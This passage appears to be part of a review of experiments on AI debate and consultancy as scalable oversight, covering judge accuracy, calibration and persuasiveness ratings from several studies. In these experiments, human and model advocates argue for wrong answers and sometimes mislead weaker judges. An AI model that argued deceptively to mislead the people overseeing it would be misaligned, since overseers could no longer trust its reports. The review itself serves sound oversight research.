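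Calibration error measures the gap between how confident judges were and how often they were right, averaged across ten-point bands of confidence. Judges were best calibrated in human debates but overconfident near the top of the scale in every condition. When the judge of a human debate was at least 95% sure, the verdict was right only 88% of the time.

Only human debate had an average score above −1, the score for declaring 50% at the outset and stopping. The other three averages were lower because judges were overconfident. A judge who is right 74% of the time and always reports 74% would average about −0.83 before the penalty for extra rounds, which is at most 0.20 for four rounds. Judges of human consultancies averaged −1.24, so they lost a good deal by being very sure of wrong answers.

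Michael and colleagues estimated that even a perfect judge would match the answer key only about 92.5% of the time, because the debaters thought some of its answers were arguable or wrong. Judges of human debates came within 8.5 percentage points of that rate.

The result comes from one kind of question, a limitation that Michael (2024) repeated in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), a later study with AI advocates and human judges, also found that debate had an advantage over consultancy, of 4 to 10%, on claims about COVID-19 and climate change.

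### Good liars and bad ones

With GPT-4 as the advocate, debate had no advantage. The reason becomes clearer when the consultancies are split by which answer the consultant defended.

Judges were right in 60% of sessions in which a human consultant defended the wrong answer. They were right in 74% of all sessions with human consultants, who defended each answer about half the time, which implies that they were right in nearly 90% of sessions with an honest one. When GPT-4 was the consultant, judges were right more often when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%).

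The judge in a consultancy knows which answer the consultant is defending but not whether it is right, so a consultant who refuses to answer questions seems to be defending the wrong answer. The human consultants learned to seem cooperative while withholding the passages that mattered. If a judge asked for evidence for the other side, the consultant could say there wasn't any.

GPT-4 was bad at lying. In their review meetings, the participants advised one another to ask it for a summary of the whole story or about the other answer, because its responses often revealed that it was lying. A judge who caught a lie had a strong reason to choose the other answer. When GPT-4 was honest, a judge who found nothing wrong might still wonder whether they had missed a lie, and GPT-4 did little to settle the doubt. About 26% of the material it quoted in consultancies repeated earlier quotes, compared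 with 2% for human consultants.

So the 80% accuracy in GPT-4 consultancies is weak evidence of how judges would do against a competent liar. Michael and colleagues think GPT-4's training to be helpful and honest may partly explain its weakness. Somewhat later models had the same problem. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes an attempt to have non-programmers judge arguments about what a piece of code would output. The researchers dropped the project after two pilots, mainly because they couldn't get models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus to argue competently for wrong answers to easy questions. All of these models are now several generations old.

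Michael and colleagues compare people with GPT-4 and conclude that as advocates become more skilled, judges do better in debates and worse in consultancies. Judges' accuracy rises from 78% with GPT-4 to 84% with people in debates, and falls from 80% to 74% in consultancies. But each trend rests on two points, and neither difference between GPT-4 and people was statistically significant. People and GPT-4 also differ in more than skill, since a model might argue well but be reluctant to lie.

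### Different judges, and the same question twice

Some judges did much better than others. The top two judged 36 human debates between them and got every one right, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90% of the time. A judge with an 84% chance of being right in each debate would get 36 in a row only about once in 500 attempts. Luck is a more plausible explanation than that figure suggests, though, because Michael and colleagues picked out the top two after seeing the results.

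How much a judge's ability matters seems to depend on the protocol. Michael and colleagues fitted a statistical model that estimates how widely judges' ability varies in each condition. Converted to percentages, its estimates imply that a fairly weak judge (one standard deviation below average) would be about 79% accurate in human debates, and a fairly strong one (one standard deviation above) about 90%. The range is 60% to 86% in human consultancies and 52% to 97% in GPT-4 consultancies, where judges who had learned how to question GPT-4 could almost always tell when it was lying and those who hadn't were close to guessing. These are rough estimates from small samples, and the model is built so that its estimate of variation can't be lower in any other condition than in human debates.

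Michael and colleagues also ran more than one debate on some questions to see how much the outcomes varied. Each repeat had a new judge, because nobody could judge two questions about the same story. The variance in whether the verdict was right averaged 0.15 within a repeated question, compared with 0.13 across all human debates. This means that one verdict was right and the other wrong in roughly 30% of pairs of debates on the same question, and in about 26% of pairs drawn from all human debates.

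If certain questions had misled nearly everyone, verdicts on the same question would have agreed more often than that. The evidence is limited, because there were only about 1.5 debates per question on average, but it suggests that most wrong verdicts depended on who was judging or on how a particular debate went. The repeated debates don't separate the effect of the judge from the effect of what the debaters wrote.

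### Where the wrong verdicts came from

Michael and colleagues reviewed about 24 human debates and 25 human consultancies that ended in wrong verdicts, so each percentage represents only a few sessions.

Many of the mistakes in debates look avoidable. In a quarter of them, the judge stopped after one round. In another 8%, the judge stopped immediately after switching sides, before anyone could respond to the new reasoning. Together these make up a third of the errors, or eight debates. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring one more round in both situations. If that had corrected all eight verdicts, accuracy would have been about 90%. They also suspect that judges stopped early because another round takes time and effort, which the scoring rule didn't account for.

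Stopping early may not have caused the wrong verdicts, however. The researchers tagged only those verdicts, so the figures don't show how often judges stopped after one round and got the answer right. The honest debaters also made mistakes. They often left out important evidence, and they failed to engage with the other side's case in 21% of the debates with wrong verdicts.

Consultancies failed for a different reason. In 52% of those that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge never got the decisive evidence out of a dishonest consultant, and only 8% ended after a single round. More patience would probably not have helped much, since these judges already asked for more rounds than debate judges did. Michael and colleagues expect the problem to get worse with more capable experts and larger bodies of evidence.

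Bowman (2023), the study's senior author, was less hopeful about easy gains in debate. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, he called 84% accuracy good but not perfect. He said that reaching it had taken many months of intensive work and that there might not be many easy gains left on QuALITY.

### Why the 2023 result differed

All three studies used questions from the same dataset, but they had little else in common.

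| | One argument each (2022) | With rebuttals (2022) | Open-ended debate (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advocates | Freelance writers | Freelance writers | Mostly competitive debaters |
| Judges | 194 online workers | 16 freelancers, chosen from 32 | The same 19 people who debated |
| Access to the story | All of it, for 90 seconds | All of it, for up to five minutes per judgement | Quotes only |
| Length of debate | One turn | Two turns | Until the judge stops, 2.7 rounds on average |
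| Judge's questions | No | No | Yes |
| Questions | Those with a strong distractor | Those with a strong distractor | Hard ones on which all careful readers agreed |
| Baseline | Story and quotes, no arguments | Story and quotes, no arguments | Consultancy |
| Accuracy in debate | 68–72% | 72%, counting abstentions as errors | 84% |
| Accuracy in baseline | 72–74% | 75%, counting abstentions as errors | 74% |

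The range for the one-turn study covers three groups of questions, and the figures for the two-turn study come from the more lenient payment scheme.

The two experiments used different baselines. The 2022 experiment tested whether arguments help a judge who already has the story and the best quotes from both sides. The 2023 experiment tested whether two opposed advocates are better than one. Both results could be correct. Perhaps judges in the 2023 debates did well mainly because the two opponents together supplied quotes from both sides, and would have done as well with the quotes alone. Michael and colleagues didn't test judges who had quotes but no arguments, so their experiment can't rule this out.

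Two of the three explanations they offer for the change are that their debates had no fixed end and that their judges could ask about whatever they didn't understand. A debater who lies in the last turn of a two-turn debate can't be caught, but one who might face another round has a reason to be careful.

Their remaining explanation is that the information gap was larger in 2023. Judges in 2022 could get about 68% of the questions right just by skimming, and may have paid little attention to the arguments. They could also look up a quote to see whether an advocate had taken it out of context. Judges in 2023 usually started near 50% and had to rely on an opponent to expose a misleading quote.

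The participants may matter as well. Those in the 2023 study had mostly trained in competitive debate, served as both debaters and judges, and met to discuss what had gone wrong. Defending wrong answers would have taught them some of the tricks to look for when judging. The 2023 filter also removed many of the ambiguous questions that had worried Parrish and colleagues, which could have raised accuracy.

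In the second 2022 study, arguments did not help judges who could read the story, even with a rebuttal, better-selected judges and more time. Khan and colleagues' human judges later reached 88% accuracy in fixed three-round debates between language models, so a debate doesn't need to be open-ended for judges to reach high accuracy when the story is hidden. Khan and colleagues also tested separately whether letting the judge ask questions helps.

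The three studies changed too many features at once to show which ones produced the difference. A new experiment could change one feature at a time, for example by keeping the 2023 rules and participants but giving the judges 90 seconds with the story. Adding a group of judges who see both sides' quotes but no arguments would show how much of the 84% came from the debating.

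## The same AI debates before human and model judges

By late 2023, language models could argue well enough to replace human debaters. Khan and colleagues had both people and models judge the same AI advocates, so their study shows how much the results depend on the judge. Unlike the earlier studies, it also includes smaller experiments that changed one rule at a time. All of its models date from 2023, so its accuracy figures are a poor guide to current systems.

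### Accuracy with people and with GPT-4-Turbo

In the main experiment, GPT-4-Turbo was the advocate and wrote 16 drafts of each argument. Another copy of GPT-4-Turbo, which couldn't see the story, read each draft alongside a stock reply from the opponent and estimated how likely the advocate's answer was to be right. The draft with the highest estimate went into the transcript. This procedure, best-of-16 sampling, makes an advocate more persuasive without further training.

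Debaters often repeated themselves without guidance, so Khan and colleagues told them to explain the context in the first of the three rounds, attack the opposing case in the second and answer criticism in the third. The table gives judge accuracy.

| | People | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |
| Answering with the story | Not tested | 92.5% |

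For GPT-4-Turbo, debate closed most of the gap between answering without the story and answering with it:

$$\frac{75.6 - 48}{92.5 - 48} \approx 62\%.$$

Consultancy closed about 13% of the gap. The nearest figure for people who had read the story is the 89% that Pang and colleagues' annotators scored on hard questions. Khan and colleagues filtered their questions more strictly, and expect that people who had read the story would score at least that well on them.

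The debate and consultancy figures come from only 47 questions, so the standard error on GPT-4-Turbo's 76% is about six points. People made 953 judgements on those questions, but their 60% for answering directly comes from a separate batch of 24. Their 28-point gain is therefore the difference between scores on different sets of questions. Debate also beat consultancy on a larger set of 400 questions, which only models judged.

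People were 12 points more accurate than GPT-4-Turbo in debates and 24 points more accurate in consultancies. Better questioning can't fully explain their lead in consultancies, because in some consultancies GPT-4-Turbo asked the questions and people only read the transcript. People also differed more from one another in consultancies than in debates, mainly when the consultant defended the wrong answer. An opponent seems to point out some of the flaws that a sceptical judge would otherwise have to find alone.

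People who judged debates were underconfident. In static debates, where judges only read a finished transcript, Khan and colleagues discarded every judgement made with less than 75% confidence. This left 65% of the questions, and accuracy on them was 94%. GPT-4-Turbo, by contrast, was overconfident when it judged the same transcripts.

Khan and colleagues read all 161 sessions in which human judges reached the wrong verdict and tagged the causes. One cause in 67% of these debates was the honest debater's poor choice of quotes, which often left out one that would have settled the question. In 25%, the judge had misread something or overlooked important evidence. In 74% of the consultancies, the judge couldn't get the important evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Each human judgement used a newly generated transcript, so two people who disagreed about a question had also read different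 debates.

### From 30 recruits to 21 judges

The human judges were trained and selected. Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people through Pareto, a platform for paid annotation work. The recruits practised for a week on 24 easy questions, seeing the right answer after each verdict, and then spent a week on 24 hard questions without feedback. Khan and colleagues dropped everyone in the bottom quarter for agreement with the group's consensus and everyone whose written explanations were poor, which left 21 judges.

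The researchers selected recruits by agreement rather than accuracy because the method is meant for questions without an answer key. When they checked afterwards, ranking the recruits by accuracy gave nearly the same order. The selection therefore probably raised accuracy too, so ordinary readers might not reach 88%.

Selecting judges for agreement also inflates any later measure of their agreement. Suppose 24 of the 30 recruits read a certain kind of question one way and six read it another way. Two recruits picked at random would agree about 67% of the time. Without the six, the rest would always agree, although the questions would be just as ambiguous. If the 24 shared a mistake, the selection would have removed the only recruits who were right.

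On these questions, the consensus was usually correct, so the procedure did little harm. But agreement among the 21 judges is weak evidence that a question has only one defensible answer, because the people most likely to disagree had already left the pool.

### Measuring persuasiveness

Khan and colleagues measure a debater's persuasiveness by how often judges choose its answer. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so two debaters argue each question twice, swapping sides, and the win rate is the average. They then convert the win rates into Elo ratings, a system that chess players use. If two debaters have ratings $E_1$ and $E_2$, the expected win rate of the first is

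$$\bar{\omega}_1 = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_2 - E_1)/400}}.$$

Equal ratings give 50%. If the first debater is 100 points ahead, the exponent is −0.25 and

$$\bar{\omega}_1 = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-0.25}} \approx \frac{1}{1.56} \approx 64\%.$$

A debater with a 200-point lead has an expected win rate of about 76%. Only differences between ratings matter, so Khan and colleagues set the rating of one debater, Claude 2.1 with a single draft, to zero. They choose the other ratings to fit the observed win rates as closely as possible. Calculating the ratings doesn't require an answer key, so a developer could rate debaters on questions whose answers nobody knows.

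The rating requires a judge, and a different judge can produce different ratings. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) uses the same win rate and a similar rating. It warns that such measures rely entirely on the judge's decisions, and that the judge's prior beliefs may affect how open the judge is to persuasion.

### Three models judge the same transcripts

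Khan and colleagues compared 20 debaters in a tournament. They made the debaters from four models by varying the number of drafts and, for some, adding a step in which the debater revised its argument after criticism. The debaters played 40 matches on 291 questions, judged by GPT-4-Turbo. Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo then judged the same transcripts. Because only the judge changed, this is the cleanest comparison of judges in the study.

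The table shows how often each judge chose the answer of the debater named first, in four of the matches.

| Match | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 2.1 | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 (revised after criticism) v GPT-3.5-Turbo (one draft) | 86.5% | 78.7% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (16 drafts) v Claude 2.1 (16 drafts) | 53.5% | 56.9% | 54.9% |
| Claude 2.1 (four drafts) v Claude 2.1 (revised after criticism) | 58.7% | 56.9% | 49.7% |
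| GPT-3.5-Turbo (16 drafts) v Claude 2.1 (one draft) | 42.3% | 49.7% | 52.7% |

All three judges favoured the same debater in 33 of the 40 matches. In two of the other seven, the debaters' win rates were within one percentage point of 50% under every judge. The overall rankings were also similar. The top three debaters were always GPT-4-Turbo with 8, 16 or 32 drafts, and the bottom four were always the same versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo.

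The judges agreed less about the size of the differences. In the first match in the table, the formula gives a lead of about 320 points when GPT-4-Turbo judges, 230 when Claude 2.1 does and 150 when GPT-3.5-Turbo does. Better judges produce larger rating gaps because they tell good arguments from bad ones more reliably. A judge who guessed at random would give every debater a 50% win rate and the same rating.

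The middle rankings also changed with the judge. Claude 2.1 with 16 drafts came fourth when GPT-4-Turbo judged, seventh when Claude 2.1 did and eighth when GPT-3.5-Turbo did. Khan and colleagues suggest that GPT-4-Turbo favoured these arguments more because it had also picked the best drafts. They found no clear sign that judges favoured debaters built on their own model.

GPT-4-Turbo was also the most accurate of the three judges, whichever debaters it judged. Similar win rates, like equal accuracy figures, don't mean that judges reached the same verdicts.

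### Why persuasive debaters helped and persuasive consultants didn't

If persuasive debaters simply won more often, accuracy wouldn't change, because one side of each debate is always right. Khan and colleagues therefore rated each debater separately on the right answers, $E^C$, and on the wrong ones, $E^I$. For a debate between two copies of the same model, the formula gives

$$\text{judge accuracy} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(E^C - E^I)/400}}.$$

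Suppose a model's rating is 100 points higher when it defends the right answer than when it defends the wrong one, which gives 64% accuracy. If extra drafts add 80 points to both ratings, accuracy stays at 64%. If they add 100 points on right answers and 50 on wrong ones, the advantage grows to 150 points and accuracy rises to about 70%.

Debaters with higher overall ratings had a larger advantage when arguing for the right answer, and judges were more accurate in debates between two copies of a higher-rated debater. The trend held with all three model judges and on questions that hadn't appeared in the tournament.

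A likely reason is how debaters used quotes. The more persuasive versions of a model accurately quoted more of the story, and weaker debaters were more likely to make quotes up. The story usually contains better evidence for the right answer, so skill at finding quotes helps the honest side more. This also means that persuasiveness partly reflected how well a debater read the story. The choice of underlying model affected ratings more than the number of drafts did, and the models differ in many abilities besides persuasion.

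A consultant has no opponent to find the quotes it leaves out. As consultants produced more drafts, they improved more at defending wrong answers than right ones, and judges' accuracy fell. Khan and colleagues suggest that training had already made their models good at arguing for right answers and bad at arguing for wrong ones, which left more room to improve on the wrong ones. Their fitted trend line also includes one point that they calculated rather than measured. A consultant who always wins would leave judges with 50% accuracy, because it argues for the right answer half the time.

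There is less evidence from human judges. In a separate trial with 32 questions, people judged two weaker debaters, GPT-3.5-Turbo with 16 drafts and Claude 2.1 with four. Their accuracy in debates was lower than in any of the trials with GPT-4 models, where it ranged from 86% to 92%. The model judges had rated GPT-3.5-Turbo at −60 and Claude 2.1 at 79, a gap of 139 points, but people's results with the two were very similar. Their results were clearly better with GPT-4-Turbo with 16 drafts, which was rated only 62 points above Claude 2.1. Khan and colleagues conclude that people and models differ in what persuades them.

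The gains also depended on which model picked the drafts. When GPT-4-Base, a version not trained to follow instructions, picked them and GPT-4-Turbo judged the debates, accuracy was lower and less closely linked to the debater's rating. Part of the improvement therefore came from tailoring arguments to the judge. Kenton and colleagues later found that persuasiveness and accuracy were less closely linked on other tasks.

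### Quotes without arguments

The 2023 study of human debaters left open whether judges needed the arguments or only the quotes from both sides. Khan and colleagues tested this with GPT-4-Turbo as both advocate and judge. In both debates and consultancies, the judge was most accurate with quotes alone, less accurate with quotes and arguments, and least accurate with arguments alone.

So the debaters' arguments made this judge less accurate. Free text let the dishonest side lie or present its evidence misleadingly. The debaters still competed in the quotes-only version, since each side chose the passages that helped its case. Debate may therefore help mostly because two opposing sides search the story for evidence, and their arguments may add little or do harm.

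Khan and colleagues kept the arguments in their main experiments because people find them more natural to read, and didn't test human judges with quotes alone. Of the 16 human judges they surveyed, 81% said they relied mostly on quotes. The result also fits the 2022 studies, in which arguments didn't help people who already had the story and the quotes.

### More questions and more rounds

People were equally accurate in static debates and in interactive ones, where they could ask questions after each round. They were more accurate in debates than in consultancies in both versions, though the evidence was stronger for static sessions (p = 0.001) than for interactive ones (p = 0.048). On the larger set of 400, every model judge became less accurate in debates when GPT-4-Turbo asked the questions.

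Khan and colleagues were surprised that asking questions didn't help human judges, since questions let a judge direct the debate towards whatever is still unclear. Michael and colleagues had let judges ask questions because silent judges were left confused about basic points. The results may differ because Khan and colleagues told their debaters to explain the context. Another possible reason is that the most common problem was a missing quote, and a judge who hasn't read the story doesn't know which passage to ask for.

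Khan and colleagues ran sessions of up to six rounds, and model judges were most accurate in debates of one or two. GPT-4-Turbo stayed about as accurate in longer debates, but GPT-3.5-Turbo got significantly worse after the second round. In consultancies, accuracy rose with more rounds, possibly because repeated questioning made the judge less inclined to believe the consultant. Comparing the protocols at a fixed number of rounds can therefore favour one over the other. Khan and colleagues chose three rounds to give debaters time to criticise each other and respond.

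### Order, length and instructions

Swapping the labels and order of the two answers also sometimes reversed a model judge's verdict on an otherwise identical debate. GPT-3.5-Turbo was the most affected, while GPT-4-Turbo was about as consistent as people when judging debates. Khan and colleagues therefore had models judge each debate in both orders and averaged the scores.

Averaging a judge's scores across the two answer orders stops the judge from gaining by favouring one position, since always choosing answer A would score 50%. But if the judge picks the right answer in one order and the wrong answer in the other, the debate counts as half right, and there is no way to tell which verdict was the judge's real one.

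When debaters aimed for 100, 200 or 300 words, GPT-4-Turbo gave higher ratings to those that wrote more. Khan and colleagues rejected arguments outside a range of 70 to 150 words so that debaters could not get better ratings just by writing more.

The judge's instructions had a large effect on its verdicts. With an early prompt, the judge model gave unverified quotes as much weight as verified ones. Khan and colleagues discovered this by editing finished debates so that one side's verified quotes appeared as unverified, which barely changed the judge's accuracy. After they rewrote the prompt, the same model's accuracy rose when they marked the dishonest side's quotes as unverified and fell when they did this to the honest side's quotes, as it should.

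Showing GPT-4-Turbo four example debates with the right answers raised its accuracy by about six points, which closed half of its gap with human judges. Taking a majority vote over several judgements of the same transcript added about four points in debates but slightly lowered accuracy in consultancies. Khan and colleagues also trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on 569 samples from the 2023 human debates. It became about as accurate as Claude 2.1 when they trained it to predict the right answer, but less accurate when they trained it to imitate the human judges' reasoning.

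Models that had to defend a wrong answer often conceded, which made the judge's task easy. Instructions to the advocates could therefore raise accuracy just by causing more concessions. When Khan and colleagues gave the dishonest debater tips on deception, accuracy went up, usually because the debater admitted that its answer was wrong. Rewording a small part of the consultant's prompt made it concede on an extra 3% of questions. Khan and colleagues therefore tuned their prompts to win debates and consultancies, and gave both sides the same instructions.

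### Does the judge's skill matter?

Khan and colleagues conclude that "the debate protocol is robust to variation in judge skill". Their results support this for the ranking of the protocols, since debate beat consultancy with human judges and with all three model judges. More persuasive debaters also led to higher accuracy with each model judge.

The level of accuracy differed between judges. At 88% accuracy, about one verdict in eight is wrong, and at 76%, about one in four. That difference would matter to a developer who wants to train a system on these verdicts. Judges with different accuracies must also reach different verdicts on some questions, even if debate is the better protocol for every judge.

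On the larger set of questions, debate's advantage over the other protocols grew as the judge became more capable. Khan and colleagues advise researchers to use a judge at least as good as GPT-4-Turbo, because weaker models often gave confusing results and were easily misled by trivial features of an argument. The judges they used don't cover the full range of skill, since the people had passed a selection process and the models had carefully tuned prompts.

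### Results beyond the hidden stories

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* draws its evidence from one dataset with an information gap, QuALITY, but its title reads like a general finding. In the published conference abstract, Khan and colleagues also generalized too far, writing that debate "consistently helps both non-expert models and humans answer questions". A revised version limits the claim to QuALITY.

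Khan and colleagues also tried debate without hiding any text from the judge, and it mostly failed. With GPT-4 as both debater and judge, debate did worse than simpler prompting methods on nine of ten datasets. The exception was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Claude 2 also answered general-knowledge questions no better with GPT-4's debates than without them. A judge who can see the whole problem can often do better by ignoring the debate, and debaters struggle to argue plausibly for wrong answers in mathematics or general knowledge.

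These failures appear in an appendix, and Khan and colleagues say that harder questions, better models or training might change the result. The experiments with hidden stories show that debate works well in at least one setting, but not how common such settings are. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) later found that more capable debaters or judges made little difference on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, unlike on QuALITY.

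Fleming's small replication, *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, supports the basic result. Fleming ran the original code on 40 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo in every role and only one draft per argument. Accuracy was 40% with direct answering, 75% with interactive debate, 82.5% with debate and 85% when the judge read the story. With consultants, accuracy was 97.5% when they defended the right answer and 32.5% when they defended the wrong one. The average of these two figures is 65%, but Fleming reports 57.5%.

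The two kinds of debate differ by only three verdicts, which could easily be chance with so few questions. The 97.5% figure fits the idea that consultants have little room to improve on right answers. Fleming's replication used the same code, model and dataset, so it shows that the result is repeatable but doesn't test whether it extends to other tasks. It also can't confirm that persuasiveness raises accuracy, since every debater had the same single draft.

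Newer models have allowed a better test without a hidden text. Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments. Human judges were more accurate after the debates than before. In one set of trials with model judges, accuracy rose from 85% to 90% for GPT-5.2 and fell from 85% to 79% for Claude Sonnet 4. The fall wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.068), and judges who start at 85% have less room to improve than those who start near 50%.

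## Model judges across tasks, protocols and levels of ability

Khan and colleagues' debates mostly failed when no text was hidden from the judge. But in most of those failures, the judge was the same model as the debaters, so it had little to learn from them. Kenton and colleagues tested judges weaker than the debaters, both with and without hidden information.

### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues drew 128 questions from each of nine datasets and gave each question two possible answers. Gemini Pro 1.5 was the advocate in their main experiments. Gemma 7B was the weakest judge, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 were better and about equal to each other, and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself was the strongest.

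Three of the tasks had an information gap: QuALITY, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles) and a version of GPQA (very hard science questions) in which only the advocates could read an expert's explanation of the right answer. Five tasks had only a capability gap: GPQA without the explanation, MMLU (school and college subjects), TruthfulQA, GSM8K (school arithmetic, with two short programs as the answers) and PrOntoQA (artificial logic puzzles). The ninth task, MMMU, has college-level questions with images, and only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge them.

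For most of the multiple-choice datasets, the wrong answer was a random one instead of the best distractor. A random wrong answer is often easy to dismiss, so the judge needs less help.

### Debate compared with direct answering

Debate beat consultancy on both kinds of task. Earlier evidence for this came only from QuALITY. The comparison with direct answering depended on the task and the judge:

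| Judge | Information gap | Capability gap only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No gain from debate | Debate worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Debate better | Debate better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Debate better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Debate better | Debate worse |

On the tasks with an information gap, every judge did best when it could read the source text. Even Gemma 7B did better with the text than with a debate about it between two stronger models.

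Kenton and colleagues think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate. Gemini Pro 1.5 had the same abilities as the debaters, so there was no capability gap when it judged the capability-gap tasks. They therefore put most weight on the other two judges, and conclude that debate had little or no advantage over direct answering. The evidence for even a small advantage is weak, because it comes from only one of the four judges, and its p-value of 0.037 would not be significant after correcting for testing four judges.

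Debate and direct answering didn't differ significantly on the image task (p = 0.11). The paper's main text says consultancy was significantly worse than debate on this task, but its appendix says the difference wasn't significant.

Kenton and colleagues suspect that ordinary training puts debate at a disadvantage. Developers train and test models on answering questions, and a model may rarely have judged a debate. If so, training the judge on debates should help.

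They also read 24 debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly. In 11 of the 12 on logic puzzles, the judge had made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. The wrong verdicts on TruthfulQA had more varied causes. In six of those 12 debates, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater had chosen a reading that supported its answer. Scoring against the answer key counts these differences of interpretation as errors.

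### More persuasive debaters on other tasks

Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts on QuALITY. To see whether this held elsewhere, Kenton and colleagues ran 512 one-round debates between five debaters, ranging from Gemma 7B to Gemini Pro 1.5 using the best of four drafts. With Gemini Pro 1.5 as the judge, stronger debaters raised accuracy somewhat on the tasks with an information gap. On the capability-gap tasks, where the judge can see the whole problem and so depends less on what the debaters write, the debaters differed little in their ratings or in the accuracy of the verdicts.

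The ratings also changed with the judge. Gemini Pro 1.0 rated Gemma 7B relatively higher than Gemini Pro 1.5 did. Both Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than its general ability would suggest, and Kenton and colleagues speculate that models prefer text from their own family.

### Which null results are informative

Kenton and colleagues then changed the rules one at a time, and almost none of the changes affected average accuracy. With 128 questions, an accuracy of around 75% has a margin of error of seven or eight points. Pooling the five capability-gap tasks reduces it to about three points. These tests could therefore have missed small effects, but probably not large ones.

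One round worked as well as three, which is the most informative null result. A single simultaneous round contains no rebuttals, so these debaters' rebuttals added little, as in the second 2022 study with human writers. The theory of debate relies on the exchange between the two sides, and Kenton and colleagues call this result a mildly negative sign. They add that training might teach debaters to use the later rounds better.

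Using the best of four drafts instead of a single draft raised a debater's rating but not the judge's accuracy. Kenton and colleagues also call this result mildly negative, since choosing the best draft is a rough substitute for training. But Gemini Pro 1.5 always chose the drafts, whichever model was judging, so the result provides little evidence about what would happen if debaters adapted to a particular weak judge.

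Whether debaters wrote simultaneously or took turns made no significant difference either, even though taking turns gives the second speaker the last word. Debaters who gain little from extra rounds would also gain little from replying last, so taking turns may make a difference with better debaters.

Judges often favoured one answer position, more so in debates than in the other protocols. Running each question in both orders left average accuracy the same. This test was unlikely to show a change, because the right answer was already equally likely to be in either position, so a judge who favours the first answer gains accuracy on some questions and loses it on others.

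Suppose a judge can work out 60% of the answers and always picks the first option for the rest. If the right answer comes first half the time, the judge is right on

$$60\% + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 40\% = 80\%$$

of the questions. Swapping every pair of answers leaves accuracy at 80% but reverses the verdict on 40% of the questions. Kenton and colleagues conclude that randomising the order is enough, which is true for measuring average accuracy. It doesn't make any single verdict independent of the order. Their data can't show how many verdicts depended on order alone, because they generated new debates for the reversed questions.

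Giving the judge six example debates didn't significantly improve accuracy, but examples did help GPT-4-Turbo in Khan and colleagues' study. Asking the judge to reason step by step before deciding either made no significant difference or lowered accuracy. Kenton and colleagues suggest that weak judges that write out their own reasoning attend less to the better reasoning in the debate.

### Advocates who choose their own side

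In all of these comparisons, the consultant had to defend a wrong answer half the time. In *Open consultancy*, a forum post from 2024, Roger argued that debate should have to beat a stronger baseline, in which the consultant picks the answer it will defend. A developer would train the consultant to be as convincing as possible. If right answers are easier to defend, the consultant will learn to pick them, even if honesty is not one of its goals.

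Roger gives a simplified model in which taking the consultant's choice as the final answer works better than debate. A judge rates arguments out of 100, giving the case for the right answer 55 on average and the case for the wrong answer 50. Each rating also has independent random noise with a standard deviation of 20 points. In a debate, the right side gets the higher rating only about 57% of the time. A consultant who knows the averages but can't predict the noise does best by always defending the right answer, so the consultant's choice is correct every time.

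The model assumes that seeing both arguments together doesn't help the judge. One commenter objected that letting the judge compare the arguments is the whole point of debate. A consultant could write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational, or that it is irrational, and a non-expert might accept whichever one they saw.

Julian Michael, replying to Roger, defended the even split as a way to compare protocols. If a consultant is right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by always agreeing. Starting from an even split makes it easier to see how much information a protocol gives the judge. He agreed that nobody should use the even split in practice, and thought the fair comparison was with a version of debate in which the model also chooses its answer.

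Kenton and colleagues tested open consultancy and open debate by sorting the sessions they already had. They checked which answer Gemini Pro 1.5 gave when asked each question directly. They counted a consultancy as open if the consultant had defended that answer, and in each debate they labelled the debater who defended it the protagonist. Gemini Pro 1.5 chose the right answer on 88% of the questions with an information gap, 84% of those with only a capability gap and 71% of those with images.

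In open consultancy, the consultant convinced judges about as often when it was wrong as when it was right, so their accuracy was high when it had chosen correctly and low when it hadn't. Judges in open debate sided with the protagonist less often than judges in open consultancy sided with the consultant. They were slightly less accurate when the protagonist was right and much more accurate when it was wrong.

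Since advocates are usually right, open consultancy can still have the higher overall accuracy, as it did on the tasks with an information gap. On the other tasks, the two protocols were about equally accurate for the strongest judge, while weaker judges did better in open consultancy. Kenton and colleagues nevertheless prefer debate for training, because a judge who agrees with a model's mistakes will reinforce them.

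Both variants restricted the advocates more than an open protocol would. The consultants still had to defend an assigned answer, and the protagonist's opponent had to disagree even when the protagonist was right.

### How honest does a consultant have to be?

The human experiments from 2023 can show how much the consultant's honesty matters. Michael and colleagues' judges were right 60% of the time with a dishonest human consultant and, judging by the overall average of 74%, about 88% of the time with an honest one. For a consultant who is honest in a share $h$ of sessions,

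$$\text{judge accuracy} = 0.88h + 0.60(1-h).$$

Setting $h$ to 0.5 gives 74%. If the human consultant is instead right as often as Gemini Pro 1.5 was on the information-gap questions, $h$ is 0.88 and

$$0.88\times0.88 + 0.60\times0.12 \approx 0.85.$$

This matches the 84% that judges reached in human debates. Consultancy matches debate when the consultant is honest about 86% of the time, so debate's ten-point advantage depends on how often the experimenters made the consultant lie.

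Equal accuracy can still hide different mistakes. Suppose an expert picks an answer to each of 1,000 questions and is right on 880 of them. If judges of debates are wrong 16% of the time on every kind of question, the errors are:

| | Judge rejects a right answer | Judge accepts a wrong answer | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 106 | 48 | 154 |
| Debate | 141 | 19 | 160 |

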